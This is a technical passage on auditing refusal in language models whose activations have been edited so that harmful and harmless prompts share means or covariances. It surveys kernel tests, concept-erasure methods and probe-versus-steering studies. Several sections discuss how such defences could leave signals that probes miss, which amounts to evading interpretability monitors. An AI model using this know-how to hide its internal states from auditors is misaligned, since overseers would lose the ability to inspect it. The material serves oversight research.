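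The bandwidth matters more than the boundaries suggest, because Yan and Zhang assume that it grows in proportion to $p$. In their simulations with unequal covariances in 800 dimensions, power rose as the bandwidth fell from $2p$ to $0.5p$, but the choice within that range made no difference for detecting differences in means. The last column of the table, with $\gamma = 100$, is well outside their assumption. There, the kernel is no longer nearly linear over the distances that occur, so the test detects differences in third moments much sooner.

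A small bandwidth works this well only on clean synthetic data. Suppose two prompts are paraphrases, and the squared distance between their activations is 2,048 instead of 4,096. At the usual bandwidth, this pair gets 1.6 times the weight of an ordinary pair. At $\gamma = 100$ it gets almost 800 million times the weight, so a few near-duplicates would determine the result. An auditor using a small bandwidth would have to remove near-duplicates first and account for unequal activation lengths.

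Yan and Zhang also assume that each group's activations are a linear mixture of independent variables, and that no direction's variance grows with the dimension. The two-bell example fits this model, but the parity doesn't, because its coordinates depend on one another within a group. The table shows that the parity needs far more than $p^{3/2}$ prompts with the usual bandwidth.

Raw activations probably violate the limit on variance, since a few directions often carry most of it. The relevant number is then closer to an effective dimension, such as

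$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

If 10 directions have variance 100 and the other 2,038 have variance 0.1, the effective dimension is about 14.5, and $d_{\text{eff}}^{3/2}$ is only about 55. A test on 1,728 prompts might detect third moments, but mainly those of the 10 dominant directions, because each of the others contributes less than 0.01% of the squared distance between two activations. Whitening gives every direction equal weight but raises the effective dimension back to 2,048. Auditors therefore can't avoid the high-dimensional problem by using raw activations if they suspect the difference lies in low-variance directions, as INSEP's leftover difference seems to.

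Another remedy is to change the distance. *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) describes tests that replace the Euclidean distance with one built from separate distances for individual features. This helps if single coordinates have different distributions in the two groups. It would not help with a parity, where every coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, and it would do little for a two-bell direction at an angle to all the coordinate axes, because each coordinate would contain only a small part of the signal. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) also identifies differences in only a few coordinates and weak differences across many as difficult cases.

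### From a test to a subspace

Even a successful MMD test shows only whether the distributions differ, not in which directions. Several methods use kernels to recover these directions, and constructed data show how each one works.

Kernel SIR applies sliced inverse regression to nonlinear features of the activation rather than to the activation itself. Randall, Artemiou and Qiao (2020), in *Sufficient dimension reduction based on distance-weighted discrimination*, place it among methods that look for a function $\phi(x)$ containing all the information the activation has about the label. With a cubic kernel, one of the features is $x_1x_2x_3$, whose average is 1 in one parity group and −1 in the other. SIR detects gaps between averages, so kernel SIR recovers this product with unlimited data. MMD measures the length of the same gap in feature space.

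The product is a function, so the auditor still has to extract the three axes from it. There are also more than 1.4 billion distinct cubic features at a width of 2,048. With a kernel, the auditor doesn't have to compute them one by one, but their sampling noise still affects the estimate.

Randall and colleagues instead use the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary, which they prove lies in the central subspace if the linearity condition holds. Their classifier minimizes a convex loss, so the method finds nothing when two groups have equal means. They also warn of data piling, in which a support vector machine projects nearly all the training points of each class to a single value when there are many coordinates relative to samples.

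Kernel dimension reduction searches for the subspace directly. Fukumizu, Bach and Jordan (2009), in *Kernel dimension reduction in regression*, try a candidate projection $B$, predict the label from the projected data with kernel regression, and measure the remaining error. Up to a constant factor, this error is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left[G_Y\left(G_X^B + n\varepsilon I\right)^{-1}\right]$$

where $G_X^B$ contains the centred kernel values for every pair of projected activations, $G_Y$ contains the same for the labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stabilizes the inverse. They prove that with characteristic kernels and unlimited data, the error is smallest exactly when the label depends on the activation only through the projection. Unlike the guarantees for SIR and SAVE, this result does not need the linearity or constant-variance conditions. It applies to the parity and to the two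 bells.

In one of their simulations, the response always had mean zero and only its variance depended on one of ten coordinates. From 500 samples, kernel dimension reduction had an average error of 0.17 to 0.18, where zero means perfect recovery, compared with 0.30 to 0.57 for SAVE. But ten dimensions is far fewer than 2,048, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the minimum. The search is non-convex, so it can stop at a poor solution. Fukumizu and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a large bandwidth and lowering it gradually. With a very large bandwidth, the kernel is nearly linear and the search can follow a difference in means, but this stage gives no useful direction if a defender has matched the means.

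The parity is especially hard for such a search. A projection that contains two of the hidden axes but misses the third predicts the label no better than chance. A random three-dimensional subspace in 2,048 dimensions contains only a small part of each axis, so the error barely changes when the subspace moves slightly.

### Gradients of a fitted classifier

Gradients turn a nonlinear predictor into directions without a non-convex search over subspaces. If the probability $f(x)$ that a prompt is harmful depends on the activation only through its position in a hidden subspace, the gradient of $f$ at every activation lies in that subspace, just as it lay along $v$ in the single-direction case. Averaging the gradients can lose information because they may cancel. The average gradient outer product avoids this by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

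$$M = E\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\right]$$

The function $f(z) = z_1z_2z_3$, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, is a smooth version of the parity. Its gradient is $(z_2z_3,\; z_1z_3,\; z_1z_2)$ along the first three axes and zero along the rest. Each of these three entries averages zero, so the average gradient is zero and gives no information about the hidden directions. But their squares average 1 and the products of different entries average zero, so $M$ is the identity on the three hidden axes and zero elsewhere. Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span the hidden subspace.

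An auditor has to estimate $f$ before taking its gradient. Fukumizu and Leng (2011), in *Gradient-based kernel dimension reduction for supervised learning*, use kernel regression, whose gradients have a closed form, and then calculate eigenvectors. They warn that with two classes the label matrix allows at most two directions. That limit applies to the gradients at a single point, and averaging over points can reveal more directions, as in the parity example. For classification, they suggest estimating the directions separately in different parts of the data and averaging the projections.

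In a fixed number of dimensions, the estimate of $M$ provably converges at a rate between $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/3}$, depending on smoothness. Halving the error therefore takes 8 to 16 times as many samples. The method does not require SAVE's conditions on the distribution, but it converges more slowly than SAVE, whose error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for a group label.

Yan and Zhang expect other kernel methods to become nearly linear in high dimensions, as MMD does. Standard theory for kernel regression supports this. With the usual bandwidth and equal variance in every direction, learning a general cubic function takes on the order of $d^3$ samples, or about 8.6 billion at 2,048 dimensions. The spectral method for a three-way parity takes on the order of 93,000. With 1,728 prompts, a kernel classifier would learn almost nothing about the cubic term, and its gradients would mostly reflect noise.

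These are gradients of a classifier that the auditor fitted to recorded activations, so unlike the chat model's own gradients, they contain only information that is already in the recordings.

### What neural networks can learn

A kernel's similarity measure is fixed before training, but a neural network can learn which directions matter. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang, Fu and Lee prove that this can bring the number of samples needed close to the information-theoretic limit. They study a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and a target that is a polynomial in a few hidden directions. Gradient descent learns this target with an error that vanishes as $d$ grows, using about $d$ samples and $d^2$ time, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$.

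Early in training, each neuron's weights behave as if gradient descent were repeatedly multiplying them by the matrix

$$\Sigma_\ell = E\left[\ell'(0,y)\,xx^{\top}\right]$$

where $\ell'(0,y)$ is the slope of the loss when the network predicts zero. Repeated multiplication strengthens the directions with large eigenvalues, which lie in the hidden subspace. If this stage of training ends too early, the weights still contain a lot of noise. If it goes on too long, every neuron aligns with the strongest direction and the network loses the others. The proof therefore stops training the first layer at an intermediate point.

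The result requires $\Sigma_\ell$ to have a nonzero eigenvalue for every hidden direction. Consider what happens with labels of 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, equal-sized groups and equal means. For common losses, the slope takes opposite values $c$ and $-c$ in the two groups, so

$$\Sigma_\ell = \frac{c}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{harmful}} - \Sigma_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

This matrix is the difference of covariances, up to a constant $c$. If the covariances match too, the matrix is zero and early training has no second-order signal to amplify. Zhang and colleagues note that a different loss can often restore a missing signal when the target takes many values. With only two labels, changing the loss changes only $c$. Their theorem covers polynomial targets, so it doesn't apply to a two-valued label, but the calculation shows why the mechanism fails.

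Much less is known about what networks can learn without a second-order signal. For a three-way parity, the spectral method needs about $d^{3/2}$ samples. Zhang and colleagues review weaker guarantees for networks, which require on the order of $d^L$ samples, where $L$ is a related measure called leap complexity. It equals 3 for this parity, so the bound is 8.6 billion samples, the same as for kernel regression. These are upper bounds, so a network may need far fewer samples. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to extend their own result to staircase targets, where a network must find some directions before the others become detectable.

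### What an AUC on a mean-matched model can show

Brugere and colleagues measured high kernel AUCs on INSEP models, but the remaining gap between the means could have produced them, so we can't tell from these AUCs whether higher moments differ.

Even with equal means, a classifier could reach a high AUC from the covariances alone if the harmful group varied more than the harmless group along enough directions. A defence that also matched the covariances would remove that signal, and the earlier AUC would not show how much other signal remained.

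To test how much of a classifier's AUC the first two moments explain, an auditor can replace each group with Gaussian samples that have the group's estimated mean and covariance, then train and test the same classifier on them. If the AUC is just as high, the first two moments are enough to explain the original result. The test needs more prompts than coordinates, preferably several times more. With fewer, each estimated covariance is zero in some directions, and those directions differ between the groups by chance. That difference alone could let a classifier separate the synthetic groups.

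To check a low AUC, the auditor can also run the same classifier on synthetic Gaussian data with the same number of prompts and dimensions, and with labels set by a three-way parity. With 1,728 prompts and 2,048 dimensions, the classifier's AUC on new data would probably be close to 0.5, even though three coordinates determine every label. A similar AUC on a covariance-matched model would therefore not be evidence that the groups had the same distribution.

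## Erasing a concept by matching whole distributions

No published defence seems to match full covariances, so nobody has measured what survives such matching in a model that refuses. The closest evidence comes from concept erasure, which removes an attribute such as gender from the vectors that a model computes for text or images, so that later systems can't use it. Researchers match the means, covariances or whole distributions of groups that differ in the attribute, then train new classifiers, called probes, to try to recover it.

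### Equal means: LEACE

Singh and colleagues restate a theorem from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) that links equal group means to the failure of linear predictors. For any convex loss, replacing every activation with its group's mean never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the means are equal, the predictor's output after this replacement is constant, so the original predictor cannot have beaten a constant guess. Conversely, if a constant guess is the best linear predictor under logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero at that guess. That slope is proportional to the difference between the group means, so the means must be equal.

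LEACE is also the name of the smallest edit that achieves this. It whitens the activations, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the whitening. With two groups there is only one such direction, and EleutherAI explains in a blog post how it relates to the difference in means, $\delta$. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the pooled mean and covariance, the edit becomes

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

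The numerator is the activation's position along the LDA direction. The edit subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ proportional to that position, and both groups end up with mean $\mu$.

The edit moves activations only along $\delta$, so their components orthogonal to $\delta$ don't change. If the groups have different covariances or form separate clusters in those components, a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tested this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* on short biographies, using 768-dimensional vectors from the language model BERT. A small neural network identified the subject's gender 99.4% of the time before LEACE and 98.6% after.

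### Equal covariances: QLEACE

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend the theorem to polynomials. If the groups share all moments up to order $N$, no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ has a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. They also derive QLEACE, which gives every group the same mean and covariance while moving the data as little as possible.

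The map for each group has the same form as the one Singh and colleagues use to bring one group into line with another. QLEACE moves all the groups to a compromise instead. Its target covariance $\bar\Sigma$ solves

$$\bar\Sigma = \sum_y p_y\left(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma_y\,\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $p_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the share and covariance of group $y$. In one dimension, this makes the target standard deviation the average of the groups' standard deviations.

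Because each group gets its own map, the edit can add information about the label. Suppose two groups are equally common, and a coordinate that is always 0 or 1 equals 1 for half of group A but only a tenth of group B. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the target standard deviation is 0.4, and the target mean is 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the edit | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
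| Mean and standard deviation before | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Values after the edit | −0.1 or 0.7 | 0.17 or 1.5 |
| Mean and standard deviation after | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.4 |

Before the edit, the best possible classifier is right 70% of the time. Afterwards, the two groups have exactly the same mean and variance, but no value occurs in both groups, so a classifier can be right every time.

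Quirke and Belrose observed this effect, which they call backfiring, in image classifiers. They edited the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained networks on the result. The next table gives the area under each network's learning curve for a version of the experiment in which they standardized the pixels first. A higher number means the classes were harder to learn.

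| Network | Original images | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Equal covariances made the classes much harder for the simple network to learn, but far easier for ConvNeXt than in the original images. In the main experiments, the loss of the Swin and ConvNeXt networks stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. An auditor who stopped training after ten passes would have wrongly concluded that the edit made the classes harder for these networks to learn.

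Quirke and Belrose also edited the images directly by gradient descent, penalizing differences in means and covariances. This raised the simple network's score to 10.02 without backfiring. A third method applies the same projection to every image regardless of class, so it cannot add label information. However, it leaves some of the covariance difference in place, and it raised the score only to 8.94. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with quadratic erasure in general.

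A defender who ran QLEACE inside a chat model, with one map for prompts flagged as harmful and another for the rest, would face the same risk. The two maps could introduce differences between the groups' higher moments while equalizing the lower ones.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested a partial form of covariance matching in language models. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, applied LEACE, and then deleted the two directions in which the group covariances differed most. After each step, they trained a new neural-network probe with 128 hidden units on 7,200 examples. The labels were whether a response was safe, whether a biography described a man or a woman, and whether an answer was sycophantic.

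| Average probe accuracy | Guessing | After LEACE | After also deleting two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | .510 | .732 | .625 |
| Gender | .539 | .743 | .687 |
| Sycophancy | .560 | .693 | .563 |

The safety results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. Deleting the two directions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance on four models, including Gemma-3-27B, but only from .837 to .821 on Llama-3.2-3B.

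The covariances can still differ in thousands of other directions, so these results don't show that higher moments carry the remaining information. Avitan and colleagues regard those differences as noise and report that deleting more directions didn't reduce leakage. But with 7,200 examples and up to 5,376 coordinates, small real differences would be hard to distinguish from noise, and the additional directions they deleted may have been the wrong ones.

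### Matching the whole distribution: LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, tries to make the groups' entire distributions equal. It deletes part of the space and keeps a subspace of a chosen dimension $r$, the projector's rank. A matrix $U$ with $r$ columns defines the projection $P = UU^{\top}$, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \gamma\left\|U^{\top}U - I\right\|_F^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2\left(P X_1,\, P X_2\right)$$

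Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the vectors of the two groups. The first term, weighted by the constant $\gamma$, keeps the columns of $U$ perpendicular and of length 1. The second is the kernel distance between the projected groups. After training, the method replaces $UU^{\top}$ with the nearest exact projection. Distances within the retained subspace don't change, so the edit cannot mark the groups the way QLEACE does.

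The kernel distance uses the sum of five Gaussian kernels, with widths ranging from one eighth to twice the average distance between vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the method had trouble removing strong linear signals, so they added a cascaded version that first runs a form of LEACE and then trains the projection on what is left.

They used three datasets. The first contains 21,996 GloVe word vectors, each with 300 coordinates and labelled by its position along a "gender direction". The second, Bias in Bios, has 399,423 biographies. The third, DIAL, has 176,000 tweets in African-American or Standard American English, a distinction that serves as the dataset's stand-in for race. On Bias in Bios, they also tested how well a classifier could still predict the person's profession.

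| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender, LEOPARD alone | Gender, cascaded | Profession, cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 500 | 93.4% | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 300 | 88.9% | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| 150 | 82.1% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 69.0% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The cascaded version had to delete 618 of the 768 dimensions to bring the probe within three points of guessing. This may be partly because professions such as nursing have unequal numbers of men and women. A vector that reveals the profession therefore also helps predict gender, so complete erasure has to remove some information about the profession. But the accuracy of 79.7% with 500 dimensions is far above guessing even though the means are equal, which suggests that the nonlinear signal is spread over many directions.

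The constructed examples confined the difference to one to three directions, but a language model may encode a natural attribute redundantly. Redundancy makes the attribute easier to detect but harder to remove. An auditor looking for a refusal subspace who found three informative directions would therefore have no reason to think they were the only ones.

### Two ways to defeat a probe

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with two earlier methods, FaRM (2022) and its kernel-based successor KRaM (2023). Both train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group until the groups no longer form distinct clusters. The table gives probe accuracy for the attribute, based on the researchers' own reimplementations.

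| | GloVe, gender | Bias in Bios, gender | DIAL, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Original vectors | 100.0% | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 98.6% | 84.5% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 58.8% | 53.7% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 56.4% | 53.7% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 51.8% | 55.9% | 57.2% |
| Dimensions LEOPARD kept | 125 of 300 | 150 of 768 | 15 of 300 |

On Bias in Bios, LEOPARD preserved more information about professions, which a classifier could predict with 65.5% accuracy after LEOPARD, 55.6% after FaRM and 51.4% after KRaM. On DIAL, LEOPARD did worse at both tasks, even after deleting 285 of 300 dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection when the concept is encoded nonlinearly.

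Another measure in the study gives a different ranking on Bias in Bios. It counts the bits a probe needs to encode the labels as it learns from increasing amounts of the data, so a higher number suggests better erasure. For 100,000 biographies, the probes needed 236,900 bits after FaRM, 211,800 after KRaM and 192,200 after cascaded LEOPARD. But encoding 100,000 yes-or-no labels takes only 100,000 bits without using the vectors at all. All three probes needed more than that, presumably because they were confident and often wrong, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much information remains.

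Low probe accuracy also means different things for different methods. LEOPARD deletes dimensions, which cannot be recovered from the result. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that FaRM and KRaM learn invertible functions that only come close to being non-invertible after training. After FaRM, the GloVe vectors still spanned 295 of 300 dimensions. If a function is exactly invertible, the total variation distance between the two groups is the same before and after the edit, and a suitable classifier could separate them just as well. The edit would then have left gender in the vectors but made it hard for one type of probe to detect.

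*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after FaRM. They explain that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space isn't enough either, because it stops classifiers that are linear in that space but not nonlinear ones. It would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian, for the same reason that equal means and covariances suffice for Gaussian activations. Their method, Obliviator, instead trains a series of small networks to minimize a kernel measure of dependence between the vector and the attribute.

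### How far to trust a probe at chance

Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, trains a probe and then moves each activation a short way against the probe's gradient in each of 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight rounds. To limit damage to other information, it moves activations only in directions in which similar unedited activations vary. When they ran it after the two matching steps described above, average probe accuracy fell to .512 for safety, .539 for gender and .560 for sycophancy, all within 0.2 percentage points of guessing. In the safety experiments, average accuracy on a separate label, which of two responses was more helpful, did not fall.

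Avitan and colleagues describe these results as empirical measurements under a fixed probe, which don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the gender probe scored .539 after LEACE, the level of guessing. After they deleted two more directions, a new probe scored .606. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed information that was already there.

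The number of training examples probably matters too. After LEACE, Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe identified gender in biographies 98.6% of the time, while Avitan and colleagues averaged 74.3% on the same collection. The models and probes differed, but Saillenfest and Lemberger also used far more training data, about 260,000 biographies compared with 7,200. An auditor with only a few hundred prompts per group would probably miss even more.

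A three-way parity would be harder still. The narrowest language model that Avitan and colleagues tested has a width of 896 dimensions. At that width, the spectral method needs on the order of 27,000 examples, nearly four times as many as their probes had.

### What perfect equality costs

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information can survive if the groups' distributions become exactly equal. They measure information by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. Let $X$ be the original vector, $A$ the attribute and $Z$ the edited vector. If $Z$ reveals nothing about $A$, then

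$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The left side is the information that $Z$ retains about $X$, and the right side is the entropy of $X$ once the attribute is known. They assume there are finitely many possible vectors and no vector occurs in two groups. Each vector then determines its group, so $H(X) - H(X\mid A) = H(A)$. For two equally common groups, $H(A)$ is 1 bit, so the only information that perfect erasure has to remove is one bit, the attribute itself.

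This bound is easy to reach when the groups have the same probabilities, perhaps in a different order. Suppose men's vectors are $x_1$ and $x_2$, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and women's are $x_3$ and $x_4$, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Sending $x_1$ and $x_4$ to one output and $x_2$ and $x_3$ to another gives both groups the same distribution. Anyone who knows the gender can still work out the original vector from the output.

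If the lists differ, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that perfect erasure is still possible but the bound is out of reach. This is true of maps that send each vector to a fixed output. A random map with more outputs can still reach it. Suppose men's two vectors now have probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, while women's have 3/4 and 1/4, and the map uses three outputs:

| Original vector | Probability in its group | Sent to $z_1$ | Sent to $z_2$ | Sent to $z_3$ |
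|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (men) | 1/2 | always | – | – |
| $x_2$ (men) | 1/2 | – | half the time | half the time |
| $x_3$ (women) | 3/4 | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | – |
| $x_4$ (women) | 1/4 | – | – | always |

The outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both groups, so they carry no information about gender. Given the gender, each output still identifies a single original vector, so the map loses only the one bit that encodes gender.

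Losing only one bit of entropy doesn't guarantee that a model can use the information that remains. If every vector in each group is equally likely, any one-to-one matching between the groups reaches the one-bit bound, even one that pairs men's biographies with women's at random. Such a matching would preserve the remaining information but scramble its meaning, so a later layer trained on the original vectors couldn't use it.

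Applying the map also requires determining each vector's group and knowing the probability of every possible vector. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities from samples for GloVe and GPT-4 embeddings. They still measured less leakage than with earlier methods, but the theorem's guarantee requires exact probabilities.

### Why a refusal defence cannot go this far

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, state the condition under which a concept can be erased without losing other information. They treat a vector as a combination of the concept and other content, and assume the two are statistically independent. They then train an encoder whose output is independent of the concept, and a decoder that reconstructs the vector from that output and the concept's label. If the independence and the reconstruction are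 both perfect, the output keeps all the other content and contains no information about the concept. They note that if the other content depends on the concept, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both be achieved.

Refusal is an extreme case of that dependence. Someone who erases gender from biographies wants to keep the profession, which is only partly related to gender. A defender who erases harmfulness wants to keep the model's decision to refuse, which is almost the same variable as harmfulness in a model that refuses the right prompts. *LEACE* uses the data processing inequality to argue that a model can't use a concept that is missing from its activations. That is the goal in fairness work, but in a refusal defence it would stop the model from refusing.

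The LEOPARD tables show how severe the conflict is. If no classifier using the activations could exceed 55% accuracy on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that decided whether to refuse from those activations alone could refuse harmful prompts at most 10 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

Weaker matching has the same problem when it has to protect a task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a linear method that removes all covariance between the vector and a concept while leaving the vector's covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. This is possible for gender and profession because the labels differ. If the concept is harmfulness and the task is refusing exactly the harmful prompts, the two labels are identical, so the same covariance would have to be both zero and unchanged.

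Simai and colleagues' decoder works because it receives the label separately. A defender could instead use a similar approach, having a chat model carry the label at a different token position from the matched one. An auditor who recorded both positions could still find the label.

A defender who needs the difference to pass through a single site has to encode it there in a form that is hard to read, which is closer to FaRM than to LEOPARD. The benchmarks give little evidence of how well that could work against an auditor, because nobody trained the language models to conceal gender. Gender survives LEACE because those models happen to encode it in many ways. A defence trained against nonlinear probes might leave a difference that those probes miss but the model's later layers can still use.

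## Whether a direction that separates the prompts also controls refusal

A classifier can miss a difference that a model uses, and it can also find one that has little to do with refusal. INSEP is the clearest example of the second problem, because LDA still separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly after training.

Brugere and colleagues tested whether that separation matters for refusal. They removed one estimated direction at a time from Llama-3.2-1B, then scored the harmfulness of its replies to forbidden requests from 0 to 1. With no direction removed, the undefended model scored about .08.

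| Model | Direction removed | AUC along the direction | Harm score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | .997 | .540 |
| Undefended | LDA | 1.000 | .395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | .488 | .032 |
| INSEP | LDA | .999 | .036 |

The two INSEP scores, each averaged over three training runs, differ by less than the variation between runs. Removing a direction that separates the prompts very well therefore weakened refusal no more than removing one that separates them no better than guessing. On the undefended model, the LDA direction separated the prompts slightly better than the difference in means, but removing it weakened refusal less.

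Brugere and colleagues explain this by concluding that the LDA direction tracks the content of the prompt rather than the decision to refuse. Their evidence is that it already separates the prompts at the first layer of the "untrained" model (probably the model before INSEP training), where the request has hardly been processed. The two sets of prompts also differ greatly in subject, which makes them easy to separate by content.

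The prompts already separate at the first layer, so content alone is enough to tell them apart, but the LDA direction at later layers may also contain other information. On the undefended model, that direction must overlap with something the model uses, since removing the direction raised the harm score from about .08 to .395.

### Filters and patterns

Even if a single signal both separates the prompts and controls refusal, the best direction for reading the signal can differ from the direction in which the signal moves the activations. Haufe and colleagues made this distinction in 2014 for brain recordings, where many sensors pick up the same sources. They distinguished a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the sensors, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears at each sensor.

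Suppose a signal $s$ is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and a source of noise $n$, with a standard deviation of 2, affects two coordinates equally:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The signal appears only in $x_1$, so its pattern is (1, 0), which is also the direction of the difference in means. The groups overlap heavily along that direction, with an AUC of 0.76. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ cancels the noise, leaving only $s$, which separates the groups perfectly. This filter gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, although $x_2$ contains none of the signal. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, which covers brain–computer interfaces, also warns that a large filter weight on a channel doesn't mean that the channel resembles the extracted signal.

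Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data turns it into a pattern, up to scale. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to find which areas of the brain contributed to a speech decoder. For two groups, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write out what it does to the LDA direction $w$. With $\delta$ for the difference in means, $\Delta$ for the Mahalanobis distance and $\pi$ for the share of harmful prompts,

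$$\Sigma_{\text{pooled}}\,w = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2\right)\delta$$

The LDA direction is therefore the filter for a signal, and the difference in means is that signal's pattern. The INSEP test compared the effects of removing each direction.

The example also suggests why removing the filter direction did less damage on the undefended model. If we remove the pattern direction, only $x_2$ is left, which carries no signal. If we remove the filter direction, both coordinates become $s/2 + n$. The gap between the averages of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1, so any later layer that reads $x_1$ still receives half the signal.

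Which direction has more influence depends on how the later layers read the activation. If they read only $x_1$, a push of length 1 changes their input by 1 along the pattern and by 0.71 along the filter. If they compute $x_1 - x_2$, the same push changes the result by 1 along the pattern and by 1.41 along the filter. Researchers can't tell which case holds from statistics on the activations, so they have to intervene on real models.

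### Comparing reading and steering

Sadeghi and Becker did this with a family of directions that runs from LDA to the difference in means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to LDA's, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They tested each direction as a probe and as a steering vector, in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored the probe by its AUC on new texts. For steering, they added the direction to the activations and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted. Stronger steering also disturbs unrelated behaviour, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

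For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probe had an AUC of .96 to .98, compared with .60 to .89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and an intermediate direction beat the difference in means by 27% to 56%. That advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers estimated and tested the directions on matching texts.

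A simple rule is that only the part of a steering vector along the difference in means changes behaviour. This rule predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. In the example, the later layers behaved as if they used $x_1$ without the correction from $x_2$.

Neither concept is refusal, and the closest behaviour in the study is answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the difference in means raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Steering with the best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, which was clearly worse in only one model.

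Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of why a direction that reads a concept well may do little. Let $v$ be a small push to the activation, $J$ the matrix that converts it into changes in the model's output scores, and $p$ the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. For refusal, those tokens would include "cannot" and "won't". The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

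$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over tokens, weighted by $p$. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is small when the context gives the concept's tokens almost no chance of appearing. The third, alignment, is high when the push favours those tokens over others, and a negative value means that the push suppresses the concept.

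Across 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than trained linear probes. Each model's output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the available dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118% across the models, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had therefore relied on differences that were informative but had little influence on what the model wrote next.

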